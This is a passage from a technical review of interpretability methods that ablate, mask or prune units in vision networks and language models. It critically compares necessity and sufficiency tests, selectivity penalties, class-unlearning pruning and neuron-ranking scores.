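| 20 | −14.6 | losses concentrated on parts of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | −11.6 | 1 lost far more than any other digit |
| 6 | −1.4 | little effect |

The overall losses are much larger than in AlexNet, probably because each unit is one of only 20. Unit 19 is the closest to being specific to one class, but removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy more and also lowered accuracy on the digit 1 by more than 80 points. A search for units specific to the digit 1 would therefore favour unit 19, even though recognising the digit depends on both units.

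As with the lemons in the pruning experiment, the network without unit 3 may have gained accuracy on fives just by labelling more images of all kinds as fives. Meyes and colleagues were more hopeful and suggested that selective removal might raise a network's performance above the level it reached in training.

They also removed units in pairs, which revealed redundancy that single removals had missed. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were misclassified only when both units were removed. Removing units 5 and 10 together also raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone (3.14 and 0.45 points).

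Some digits depended on particular units more than others did. Across 20 further networks trained from different starting weights, the effect on the digits 1 and 4 usually depended heavily on which unit was removed, while the effect on 2 varied less. But the pattern differed between networks, so we cannot use it to predict which classes will have identifiable units.

A follow-up, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared activation with damage from ablation more directly. It used three small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and images of clothing. For each unit, the researchers computed the usual selectivity index and a similar index for ablation, which compares the change in accuracy on the most affected class with the average change on the others. They placed the units on a two-dimensional map according to their activations and coloured them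 by each index in turn. The two indices produced different colour patterns, and the researchers concluded that strong activation, selective activation and damage from ablation are each insufficient to establish a unit's importance. However, comparing coloured maps is a weak test because it does not measure how closely the two indices agree.

### Training with a penalty on selectivity

Ablation shows whether a trained network uses a unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. Changing the training method gives some evidence about this. Zhou and colleagues found that removing one unit did less damage to its worst-hit class when the network was trained with batch normalization or with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. When half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer were switched off at each training step, removing a unit from that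 layer did much less damage to its worst-hit class, but removing one from the layer before it did more. This use of dropout also lowered overall accuracy by 2%. Both methods change much more than selectivity, so they cannot isolate its effect.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

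Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index, taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. The average excludes the output layer, because its units must be selective for the network to classify anything. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. For each setting, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starts.

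The experiments used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and both ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the effects of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 3 times (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
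| ResNet20 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like | 10 times | about −1 point |

In the 2021 published version, Leavitt and Morcos also report an accuracy gain of over 1 point for ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet. By contrast, even the smallest reward for selectivity they tried significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one ($\alpha = 5$) brought it down to about 25%. They ruled out dead or nearly silent units as the explanation for the drop.

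A network can lower its selectivity index without losing any class information. It can add a constant to a unit's activations, which the next layer can subtract. It could also spread the information over several units, so that a weighted sum of their activations remains selective even though no single unit is.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for the second of these possibilities with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks' activations while ignoring rotations, rescaling and added constants. For all but the weakest penalty, penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another. Because the comparison ignores these changes, neither possibility can fully explain the lower index. They then searched for the most selective weighted sums of units. These became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity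 stayed about the same. This suggests that close to the output, the penalised networks still separated the classes but relied less on single units.

The experiments show that these architectures can learn to classify images with units that are far less selective than those they normally develop, but an ordinary trained network may still rely on the selective units it has. Another AlexNet might learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but the one Zhou and colleagues studied lost 15 points on bedrooms when they removed its bed unit. Similarly, the harm from rewarding selectivity in all units at once does not mean that any particular selective unit is harmful. The accuracy figures are also averages over all classes, so they could hide gains for some classes and losses for others.

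### Which activations cause the effect

These experiments treated each unit as a whole, and much of the work on labelling units looked only at the images that activate them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those images also account for most of a unit's effect. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the combined change in accuracy and loss for every image in the ImageNet validation set. They sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of these changes, regardless of whether the channel had helped or hurt.

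| Most activating images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

If activation made no difference, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect. The first layer comes close. In the last block, the effect on each of the top 100 images is about ten times the average, but those images are so few that nearly all of the total effect comes from the rest.

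This is consistent with the large class losses that Zhou and colleagues found. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, or 0.1% of the total. Even if removing a unit affected each of those images 100 times as much as any other image, they would account for only about 9% of its total effect. Adding up the sizes of the changes also counts many small ones that may never alter a decision. The total effect is therefore a poor measure of a unit's importance to a particular class.

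Judging a unit by its strongest activations is risky. One channel in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but dog-like animals also activate it at lower levels. Precision among the top 100 images would miss the response to dogs. A difference of class means or a correlation can capture it because both use the whole range of activations.

### Replacing what was removed

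Researchers can also retrain a damaged network to see whether it can do without the missing parts. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the channels from one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, choosing one of the two layers where removal did the most damage. They then retrained the network, holding the layers before the damaged one fixed. After one pass through the training data, the network was within 1 point of its original top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class has one of the five highest logits. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's channels were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points of the original.

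This recovery differs from redundancy because it required further training. With two duplicate units, the network can keep working as soon as one is removed. The damaged units may have been essential originally, even though further training could replace their function. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether every class recovered equally well.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ran a similar test on LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so removing one cuts a single connection and leaves the rest of the unit in place. They sorted all the weights in a network by absolute value and divided them into ten equal groups. They then fixed one group at zero and retrained the other weights for 20 passes through the data.

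The networks recovered from the loss of any group of weights except the largest 10%. It is unclear how much accuracy they lost in that case, because the abstract gives a final accuracy 10–20% below the original, while the results section gives about 10% for both ResNets on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. When Chen and colleagues divided the largest weights into finer bands, the ResNets recovered almost fully from the loss of any band except a narrow one around the top 0.1%.

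Large weights were not always important individually. Chen and colleagues also ranked weights by how much accuracy changed when they removed each one alone. On CIFAR-10, the top 10% by this measure and the top 10% by size shared only slightly more than 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They caution that this ranking is noisy because removing one weight from a large network barely changes accuracy. They also don't estimate how much the results vary between runs, and they note that removing the largest weights may lower accuracy partly because it removes so much of the network's capacity.

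The study therefore adds evidence about which connections a network can replace, but does not change the earlier findings about selective units. A unit in a ResNet can have thousands of incoming weights, and the critical 0.1% could belong to a few units or be scattered over many. Testing whether a network can replace its dog units would require removing whole units ranked by their scores for dogs, holding them at zero during retraining, and measuring accuracy on dogs separately.

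## Experiments that mask sets of units

Because removing one unit at a time can miss redundant units, many researchers ablate sets of units. They either ablate the units with the highest scores for a class, to test whether those units are necessary, or keep those units and ablate others, to test whether the kept units are enough.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Both designs start from a matrix of association or attribution scores. The necessity test removes the target class's own units:

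1. Rank the units in a layer by their scores for the target class.
2. Ablate the top $k$ units together.
3. Run test images of all classes through the network and record target and off-target accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger values of $k$ and plot both accuracies.

If the network needs these units for the target class in particular, target accuracy falls long before off-target accuracy does.

The sufficiency test removes the other classes' units:

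1. Select the top $k$ units for the target class and leave them intact.
2. Ablate the top units of every other class, or simply all the remaining units in the layer.
3. Record target accuracy, off-target accuracy and the false positive rate, which is the share of other images that the network labels as the target class.
4. Repeat with other values of $k$.

If the kept units are enough, the network still recognises the target class and still rejects everything else.

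A set of units can pass the test for sufficiency but fail the test for necessity, or the reverse. If ten units duplicate one another, any five may be sufficient for the class, but none is necessary. A unit that keeps its layer's activations within a normal range may be necessary for every class but sufficient for none.

### Shared units and mask size

The result also depends on how the experimenter assigns units that score high for several classes. The unit discussed earlier had the highest score in the dog row, but the highest score in its own column was for wolves. If the experimenter assigns each unit only to its highest-scoring class, the necessity test for dogs keeps this unit and the sufficiency test for dogs ablates it.

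If units can belong to several classes, the necessity test for dogs ablates those shared with wolves and probably harms wolf classification too. The sufficiency test needs a rule for whether to keep shared units. Keeping them preserves some evidence for wolves, while ablating them removes the best dog units. Running the test both ways shows how much the result depends on the rule.

Different classes can share many units. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, selected the top 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 for each class in several datasets, ranked by mean absolute activation on that class. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This ranking does not account for activation on other classes, so units that are highly active on all text appear in every set.

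There is no standard mask size. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) removes 5% to 15% of channels, depending on the network and dataset. Choosing the size that gives the best test result exaggerates a method's success, so it is better to choose it on separate images or to report the full curve of results against mask size.

Comparing two rankings at the same mask size can also mislead, so it is fairer to compare their target losses at equal off-target losses. Suppose masking the top ten units in one ranking lowers target accuracy by 60 points and off-target accuracy by 20, while masking the top ten in another lowers them by 40 and 1. If masking the top 15 in the second ranking lowers target accuracy by 60 points and off-target accuracy by only 2, the second ranking is better at finding units specific to the class, even though masking its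 top ten does less damage to the target.

### Why masking rivals raises target accuracy

The sufficiency test can mislead mainly because removing the evidence for rival classes makes the classifier more likely to predict the target class on any image. Suppose a classifier has one unit per class, and each unit's activation is the logit for its class. The table shows the labels this classifier gives four photographs before and after we mask the cat and bird units.

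| Photograph | Dog unit | Cat unit | Bird unit | Original label | Cat and bird units at zero | Cat and bird units at their means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 3 | 1 | 0 | dog | dog | dog |
| Unclear dog | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | cat | dog | dog |
| Cat | 1 | 4 | 0 | cat | dog | cat |
| Bird | 1 | 0 | 4 | bird | dog | cat |

Setting the competing classes' units to zero raises accuracy on dogs from 50% to 100%, but only because the classifier now labels every image as a dog. Accuracy would also reach 100% if the dog unit were replaced with a useless unit that has an activation of 1 on every image. The false positive rate shows the problem, since it is also 100%.

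Off-target accuracy alone does not show whether the classifier is labelling everything as a dog. It is zero here, but it would also be zero if the classifier labelled every cat as a bird and every bird as a cat. That would be a success for the dog unit, since the test has removed the units that recognise cats and birds. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two cases because it averages the share of dogs labelled as dogs and the share of other images not labelled as dogs. It falls from 75% before masking to 50% with the cat and bird units set to zero, which is no better than labelling everything as a dog.

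Mean replacement gives a different result because it fixes the other classes' logits at typical values. Over these four photographs, the cat unit's mean is 2 and the bird unit's is 1, so the classifier predicts "dog" only if the dog unit exceeds 2. It identifies both dogs and has no false positives. This is a stricter test of the dog unit, but its result depends on the images used to compute the means. If few of them showed cats, the cat unit's mean would be lower and the classifier would predict "dog" more often.

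The replacement value also matters in the necessity test. Fixing the dog units at zero removes evidence for dogs from every image. Fixing them at their means removes that evidence from photographs of dogs but adds a moderate amount to photographs of cats, some of which may become false positives. Zero replacement can also produce false positives, as in the earlier example where removing a suppressor led the classifier to label images of B as A.

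### Keeping 20 channels for ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran both tests in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the scene photographs in Places. They ranked the channels by ablation, measuring how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on a class.

The intact network's balanced accuracy on "ski resort" was 81.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing the four most important channels lowered it to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was largely specific to a few classes.

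They then kept only the 20 most important channels and removed the other 492. Balanced accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. A network that labelled every image as a ski resort would have scored 50%, so the 20 channels were enough to distinguish ski resorts from most other scenes. For this class, a small set of channels was nearly both necessary and sufficient. The experiment did not test whether association or gradient scores would have found the same 20 channels.

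### CODEC: learned groups of channels

Melander and colleagues compared activations with attributions in a method called contribution decomposition (CODEC). They ran the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet through ResNet-50. For each image, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to compute every hidden unit's contribution to the highest logit, then summed the contributions over all positions in each channel. This gave one matrix per layer, with a row for each channel and a column for each image.

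Melander and colleagues next trained a sparse autoencoder on each matrix of contributions. This is a small network that learns a set of patterns, called modes, and reconstructs its input by adding up a few of them. Each mode is a group of channels with a weight for each one, and its loading on an image is how strongly it appears there. The standard version had three times as many modes as the layer had channels. For comparison, they also trained autoencoders on the activations. The reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% of the variance in activations.

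CODEC links modes to classes by correlating each mode's loadings over the 50,000 images with an indicator for each of the 1,000 classes. This produces an association matrix with modes instead of units. The method combines association scores with gradient attribution, because it measures how closely a group's attribution follows a class label.

In the intermediate layers, contribution modes correlated more strongly with classes than activation modes or single channels did. Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never saw the class labels. But the contributions were computed for the logit of the predicted class, which usually matches the label. Two panda images are therefore scored for the same logit, while a panda image and a violin image are scored for different ones. This gives contributions an advantage in any correlation with class labels, whether or not they describe the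 hidden units better.

The masking experiments are a fairer test because they measure changes in the network's answers. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the mode with the highest correlation and ranked the channels by their weight in it. They ablated the top channels in one set of tests and kept only those channels in the other. They divided the masked network's accuracy on each class by the intact network's accuracy on that class.

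For the class "black widow", ablating 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most correlated modes, greatly reduced target accuracy and left off-target accuracy largely unaffected. Across many classes, eliminating recognition of the target required ablating fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. The researchers summarised the results as the area between the target and off-target accuracy curves, divided by the off-target area. Ablation was much more effective in the network's seventh block than in its sixth. Changing the autoencoder's settings made little difference, and specificity increased with depth under every setting.

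The comparison curves used a randomly chosen off-target class. ImageNet has six spider classes, so when the target is the black widow, a random off-target class has only about a 0.5% chance of being another spider. Ablating the black widow's channels could severely damage recognition of tarantulas but barely change the average for random classes. Testing similar classes would show more clearly whether the channels are specific to one class or to spiders in general.

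When Melander and colleagues kept only the selected channels, the network could still classify black widows but not other classes. They repeated the test for dogs as a broad category by summing all the modes whose correlation with dogs exceeded 0.2. In late layers, the network with only these channels still identified dogs, but its accuracy on all other classes was close to zero. However, they give no false positive rates, and a network that labels every image as a dog would produce the same pattern. The ablation results are therefore much stronger evidence than the preservation results.

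CODEC also compares modes rather than raw rankings of units. An activation mode groups channels that tend to be active together. It doesn't rank them by how much more active they are on black widows than on other images, so it may do worse than a good association score. The contribution modes use only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that lower the predicted logit.

### CODEC on a vision transformer

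Melander and colleagues also applied the method to ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. They treated each token like a position in a convolutional network and each hidden dimension like a channel. For each layer they ran six trials, each with ten target classes, ten off-target classes and ten images per class.

Contribution modes again allowed more specific ablation than activation modes. In the deeper half of the network, ablating activation modes from each transformer block's output harmed off-target classes more than the target, even though these modes correlated more closely with their classes at greater depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that the channels may represent a class while suppressing it, like suppressive cells in biological vision. If so, they are a large-scale example of units that are strongly associated with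 a class but have a negative effect on it. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The effects were weaker in the transformer's other components. Removing all the hidden units of a block's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that processes each token separately, lowered accuracy by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past it. Removing contribution modes had nearly this much effect in the tenth block. In the last layers it had no specific effect, although the modes' correlation with classes remained high. Melander and colleagues suggest that by those layers, the information that drives the output has moved into the residual stream.

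### Pathways that the network did not use

If a network's output is preserved when all but a few units are masked, that does not show that the network originally used those few units. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, studied methods that search for the smallest set of units that preserves the output on a single image. They call such a set a pathway.

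The difficulty comes from units that are inactive in the intact network. As in the earlier ReLU example, ablating one unit can activate another in a later layer. Ablating many units can activate many inactive ones, and a search for a small set of units may select them because they happen to produce the right output.

Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that finds such pathways on purpose:

1. Estimate each unit's effect as the absolute value of its activation times its gradient.
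2. Remove the unit with the smallest effect among those whose effect is not zero.
3. Recompute all the effects in the reduced network and repeat until the chosen number of units remains.

Step 2 protects silent units, because their estimated effect is zero until they switch on. The researchers ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and removed 90% of the units. About 69% of the units left in the pathways had been silent in the intact network.

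This algorithm was designed to fail, but distillation-guided routing, an existing method, had a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies each unit's activation by an adjustable gate, then shrinks as many gates as possible while preserving the output. When all the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected units were originally silent. When the gates started at random values, the pathways moved much further from the originally active units.

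Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting units by their contributions in the intact network, using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Both scores are zero for silent units, so the selected pathways contain none. This follows from how the scores are defined, so it is not evidence that the selected units matter.

The researchers obtained more direct evidence by restricting the network to one pathway and generating images that maximised its output. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways with only 2% of the units produced images of figs. Most pathways from the pruning methods produced noise-like images, although routing with gates starting at 1 did better. These are visual impressions of a few examples, but they support the claim that two pathways with the same output can encode very different information.

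A baseline of zero also has a drawback, because it assigns an attribution of zero to a suppressor that is inactive on dogs. Whether an inactive unit counts as contributing to the answer therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with.

The same problem can affect the sufficiency test for a whole class. An experimenter can check for it by counting the units in later layers that were inactive before masking and active afterwards. The experimenter can also fix each unit outside the kept set at its original activation on the same image, as Khakzar and colleagues do when they study a pathway's gradients. This prevents other units from switching on, but the fixed units still contribute as much as before to later layers, so this method can't show that the kept units are sufficient.

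### Removing a class from a network

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. When the data form a whole class, some methods select and suppress the units associated with that class, which in effect tests whether the model needs those units to recognize the class. The methods below use quite different scores to select the units.

| Method | Score for a unit | Compares classes? | What happens to selected units |
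|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF pruning | activation on the class, reduced if the unit is active for many classes | yes | removal, then further training |
| Orthogonal soft pruning | difference in activation between the class and the rest | yes | smaller weights |
| Neuronal path perturbation | how often the unit is among the most relevant for images of the class | no | disconnection in one layer |
| Range masking | mean absolute activation on the class | no | zero when the activation is in a set range |

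Wang and colleagues developed the TF-IDF method for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and keep their data to themselves. The devices send only each channel's mean activation on each class. If $\mu_{c,i}$ is this mean for channel $i$ and class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $n_i$ is the number of classes for which the channel is at least as active as the average channel in its layer, the score is

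$$T_{c,i} = \frac{\mu_{c,i}}{\sum_j \mu_{c,j}} \log\frac{1+C}{1+n_i}$$

With ten classes, the logarithm is about 1.70 for a channel above average on one class and zero for a channel above average on all ten. The count doesn't reflect how far above average a channel is, so weak and strong above-average activity on other classes receive the same penalty.

Wang and colleagues removed the last class from several networks trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned the highest-scoring channels, then trained the network further on the other nine classes. Accuracy on the removed class was zero immediately after pruning and remained zero. The table shows accuracy on the nine remaining classes.

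| Network | Before pruning | After pruning | After further training | Network retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| ResNet56 | 84.0% | 11.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| VGG16 | 84.4% | 17.8% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The method works well for removing a class, matching retraining from scratch in far fewer rounds of training, but it fails as a test of which channels belong to the class. A network that gives every image the same label, chosen from the nine remaining classes, would score 11.1% on those classes if they are equally common, and zero on the removed class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to between 1% and 5.4%.

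An experiment on removing two classes shows the same lack of specificity. In ResNet20, pruning channels for class 0 alone lowered the combined accuracy on classes 0 and 9 from 88.7% to 2.1%. The network therefore misclassified almost all images of class 9 before the researchers had pruned any channels for that class.

Wang and colleagues argue that the pruning must have cut the channels most relevant to the removed class, because accuracy recovers quickly after the collapse. But the recovery comes from training on images of the other classes, which also trains the network never to predict the removed class. Pruning the same number of random channels might give a similar result after such training.

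Gong, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, use a simple association score. They take the maximum activation of each channel on each image, average it over the target class and over the remaining classes, and subtract. Instead of removing the top channels, they shrink their weights. If they select $N$ channels in a layer, they multiply the weights of the $k$th by $1 - S_k$, where

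$$S_k = \max\left(\lambda,\; 1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)$$

With ten channels and $\lambda = 0.2$, the first channel loses 90% of its weight, the fifth 50% and the tenth 20%. In a network with batch normalization, a channel whose weights are shrunk to zero takes a fixed value that may not be zero, because the normalization step still subtracts a stored mean and adds a constant.

Gong and colleagues report complete forgetting of the target class with little loss on the others, usually without further training. This is better evidence of specificity than recovery after retraining. But they had trained the networks with an added penalty that makes the filters' weights in a layer close to orthogonal, to separate the features of different classes. Activation differences may not work as well in ordinary networks, where filters overlap more.

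Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use an attribution score instead in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*. They compute each unit's relevance for target-class images that were not in the training set, and list the $k$ most relevant units for each image. In one fully connected layer, they then disconnect the units that appear on many of these lists. They avoid the output layer because changes there would suppress the answer but leave the knowledge in place.

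Like activation times gradient, relevance can put a unit that gives constant support on the list for every image, and it cannot exclude such a unit because it does not compare classes. Chang and colleagues report that the model remains useful after it loses the target class, and they attribute this to redundancy in the paths for other classes. But redundancy would also protect the target class, so it can't by itself explain why only the target suffers.

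### Masking a range of activations

A shared unit may take different values on different classes, so an experiment can mask only some of those values. NeuronLens, a method by Haider and colleagues, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a unit's activations on the target class, and sets the unit to zero only if its activation falls between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range covers almost 99% of those on the target class.

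For example, suppose a unit averages 10 on business news and 2 on sports news, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The range for business is 7.5 to 12.5. The method sets the unit to zero on nearly every business article and leaves it unchanged on nearly every sports article.

Haider and colleagues compared this with masking the same units completely. They masked the top 50% of units in one late layer of the language models BERT and GPT-2, and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two tasks, sorting news into four topics and sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

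| Model and task | Target, whole units | Other classes, whole units | Target, ranges | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, range masking hurt the target class almost as much as whole-unit masking did, and it hurt the other classes less. But the damage to other classes in Llama was still severe, with losses of 48 to 66 points. On the news task, range masking lowered GPT-2's confidence on the other classes by 22.3 points, compared with 16.3 for whole-unit masking, although it reduced their accuracy less.

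Overlap between the activation distributions of different classes reduces how well the ranges can separate them. Haider and colleagues describe this overlap as limited, but their figures vary widely. In Llama, on a task with six emotions, about 42% of the overlaps they measured between pairs of classes exceeded 75%, and only about 4% were below 25%.

Range masking is also a poor test of whether a unit belongs to a class, because the mask depends on the input. It changes a unit only when the activation looks typical of the target class. In the news example, the unit might be equally important for business and sports, yet range masking would harm only business. The method can therefore remove a class more cleanly than whole-unit masking even if none of the units is specific to that class.

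Masking ranges also did less damage to general abilities than masking whole units. Before masking, Llama's perplexity on ordinary text was 7.0 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Masking whole units for a news topic raised it to 12.8 on average, and masking ranges raised it to 8.0.

Replacing whole units with their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. For the encyclopedia classes, zero replacement raised perplexity by an average of 5.2, and mean replacement raised it by 7.4 to 8.8. The researchers computed the means from Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on the same kind of text. On such text, the average squared change in each unit should be smaller with mean replacement than with zero replacement, so the size of the change to single units predicted the damage poorly. With range masking, mean replacement raised perplexity by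 less than 0.7.

Haider and colleagues chose their ranking after comparing three on the emotion task, each time masking the top 30% of whole units:

| Ranking | GPT-2, target | GPT-2, other classes | Llama, target | Llama, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | −73.5 | −10.3 | −80.5 | −51.1 |
| Differences between class means | −52.4 | −8.6 | −75.1 | −75.1 |
| Weights of a linear probe | −5.2 | −1.8 | −17.7 | −16.9 |

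Masking the units chosen by the score that ignores other classes damaged the target class the most. This does not show that comparing classes is unhelpful, because the second score sums the differences over all pairs of classes and so gives every class the same ranking, which is consistent with the equal losses in Llama. The first score also favors units with large activations, which change the most when set to zero, so it has an advantage in any test that measures only damage to the target.

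The effect of masking also depended heavily on the layer. In GPT-2, masking whole units in the second or third layer lowered accuracy by about 70 points on the target emotion and by more than 50 on the others. In the last layer, it lowered accuracy by 57 points on the target emotion and 6 on the others. Haider and colleagues found that activations for different classes overlap heavily in early layers and begin to separate around the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers. This is consistent with masking having more specific effects near the output.

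## Direct comparisons of the rankings

A few research groups have ranked the same components in two or more ways and tested every ranking the same way. This shows which ranking does better on that test, which a masking experiment that uses only one ranking cannot. Most of these groups worked with language models, where the next token takes the place of the class.

### Rank correlation, accuracy loss and coverage

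Which ranking looks better can depend on the test. Suppose ablating six units one at a time lowers accuracy on dogs by the amounts in the table, and two scores rank the units as shown.

| Unit | Points of accuracy lost | Place in ranking 1 | Place in ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The rank correlation with the accuracy losses is 0.66 for ranking 1 and −0.14 for ranking 2, which has units B to F in reverse order. But ablating the top unit lowers accuracy by only 5 points with ranking 1 and by 40 with ranking 2. Rank correlation weights every position equally, so it measures how well a score orders a whole layer. To check whether a score puts important units at the top, we can measure the accuracy lost by ablating the first few.

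Coverage is the share of inputs on which a small group of selected units accounts for the output. It increases when a score identifies many groups that each explain a few inputs, whereas an accuracy test of the top few units is unaffected by lower-ranked units.

### Information gain and ablation in five language models

In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov compared two probe-based rankings of language-model neurons with a simpler one based on differences between class means. Until then, researchers had usually ranked neurons with a probe and tested the ranking with the same probe, so a good result could come from the probe rather than the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov separated the ranking from the probe used to test it. They tested both how well the top neurons predicted a property and whether changing those neurons affected the model's output. The results supported their distinction between information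 a model encodes and information it uses.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, made a similar comparison in five recent models. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and its IP address (its numerical address on the internet), and the model had to copy one of them. The researchers first looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose removal hurt this task more than it hurt control tasks. After further filtering, between one and nine heads remained in each model. They treated each dimension of a head's output as a neuron and ranked the neurons in two ways:

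- By information gain. They used eight bins for each neuron's activation at the last token, and the two classes were requests for network information and arithmetic problems.
- By ablation. They set the neuron to zero at every token and measured the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token.

The table shows whether the two methods ranked the same neuron first. It also gives the AUROC of a simple classifier that recognises retrieval questions using only the neuron ranked first by ablation. The new data were 500 internet address records from another source and 500 trivia questions without a record.

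| Model | Heads left | First place in the two rankings | AUROC, original data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.463 |

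The two rankings agreed on the neuron in only one model. In three others they agreed on the head, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. Qwen3-8B had only one head left, so the rankings had to agree, and Gemma-4-E2B had two, so they would often agree by chance.

The disagreement about neurons may also look larger than it is, because the comparison covers only the top neuron in each ranking. The retrieval prompts contained a record and the arithmetic prompts did not, so many neurons may separate the two almost perfectly. Their information gains would then all be close to the maximum of one bit, and tiny differences would decide which neuron ranks first. In four of the five models, the top neuron by ablation was an excellent detector on the original data. In Qwen3-8B, it was hardly better than random neurons from the same head, whose AUROC averaged 0.633.

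Agreement between the rankings did not guarantee that a neuron was reliable. The top neuron in both rankings for Qwen3.5-4B had an AUROC of 1.000 on the original data but close to 0.5 on the new data. Classifiers that used all the dimensions of the selected heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971 in every model. The study did not include a gradient score and ran the procedure only once per model.

### Activations and gradients on a million prompts

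In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight scores, five of which use gradients. They studied the MLP neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of a million prompts, they selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then grouped neurons that were selected for the same prompts unusually often into communities of 2 to 128.

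A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in at least one layer:

1. Setting the community's neurons to zero changes the next-token prediction substantially.
2. Setting all the layer's MLP neurons to zero also does so, apart from a few "always on" neurons that score high on many kinds of prompt.
3. Keeping only the community and the "always on" neurons leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

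The researchers measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They required at least 0.7 in the first two tests and at most 0.2 in the third. A community could also pass in several layers together. The table gives coverage for each score on about 852,000 prompts.

| Score used to select neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, top prediction | 9.94% |
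| Standardised activation × gradient, top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, actual next token | 8.88% |
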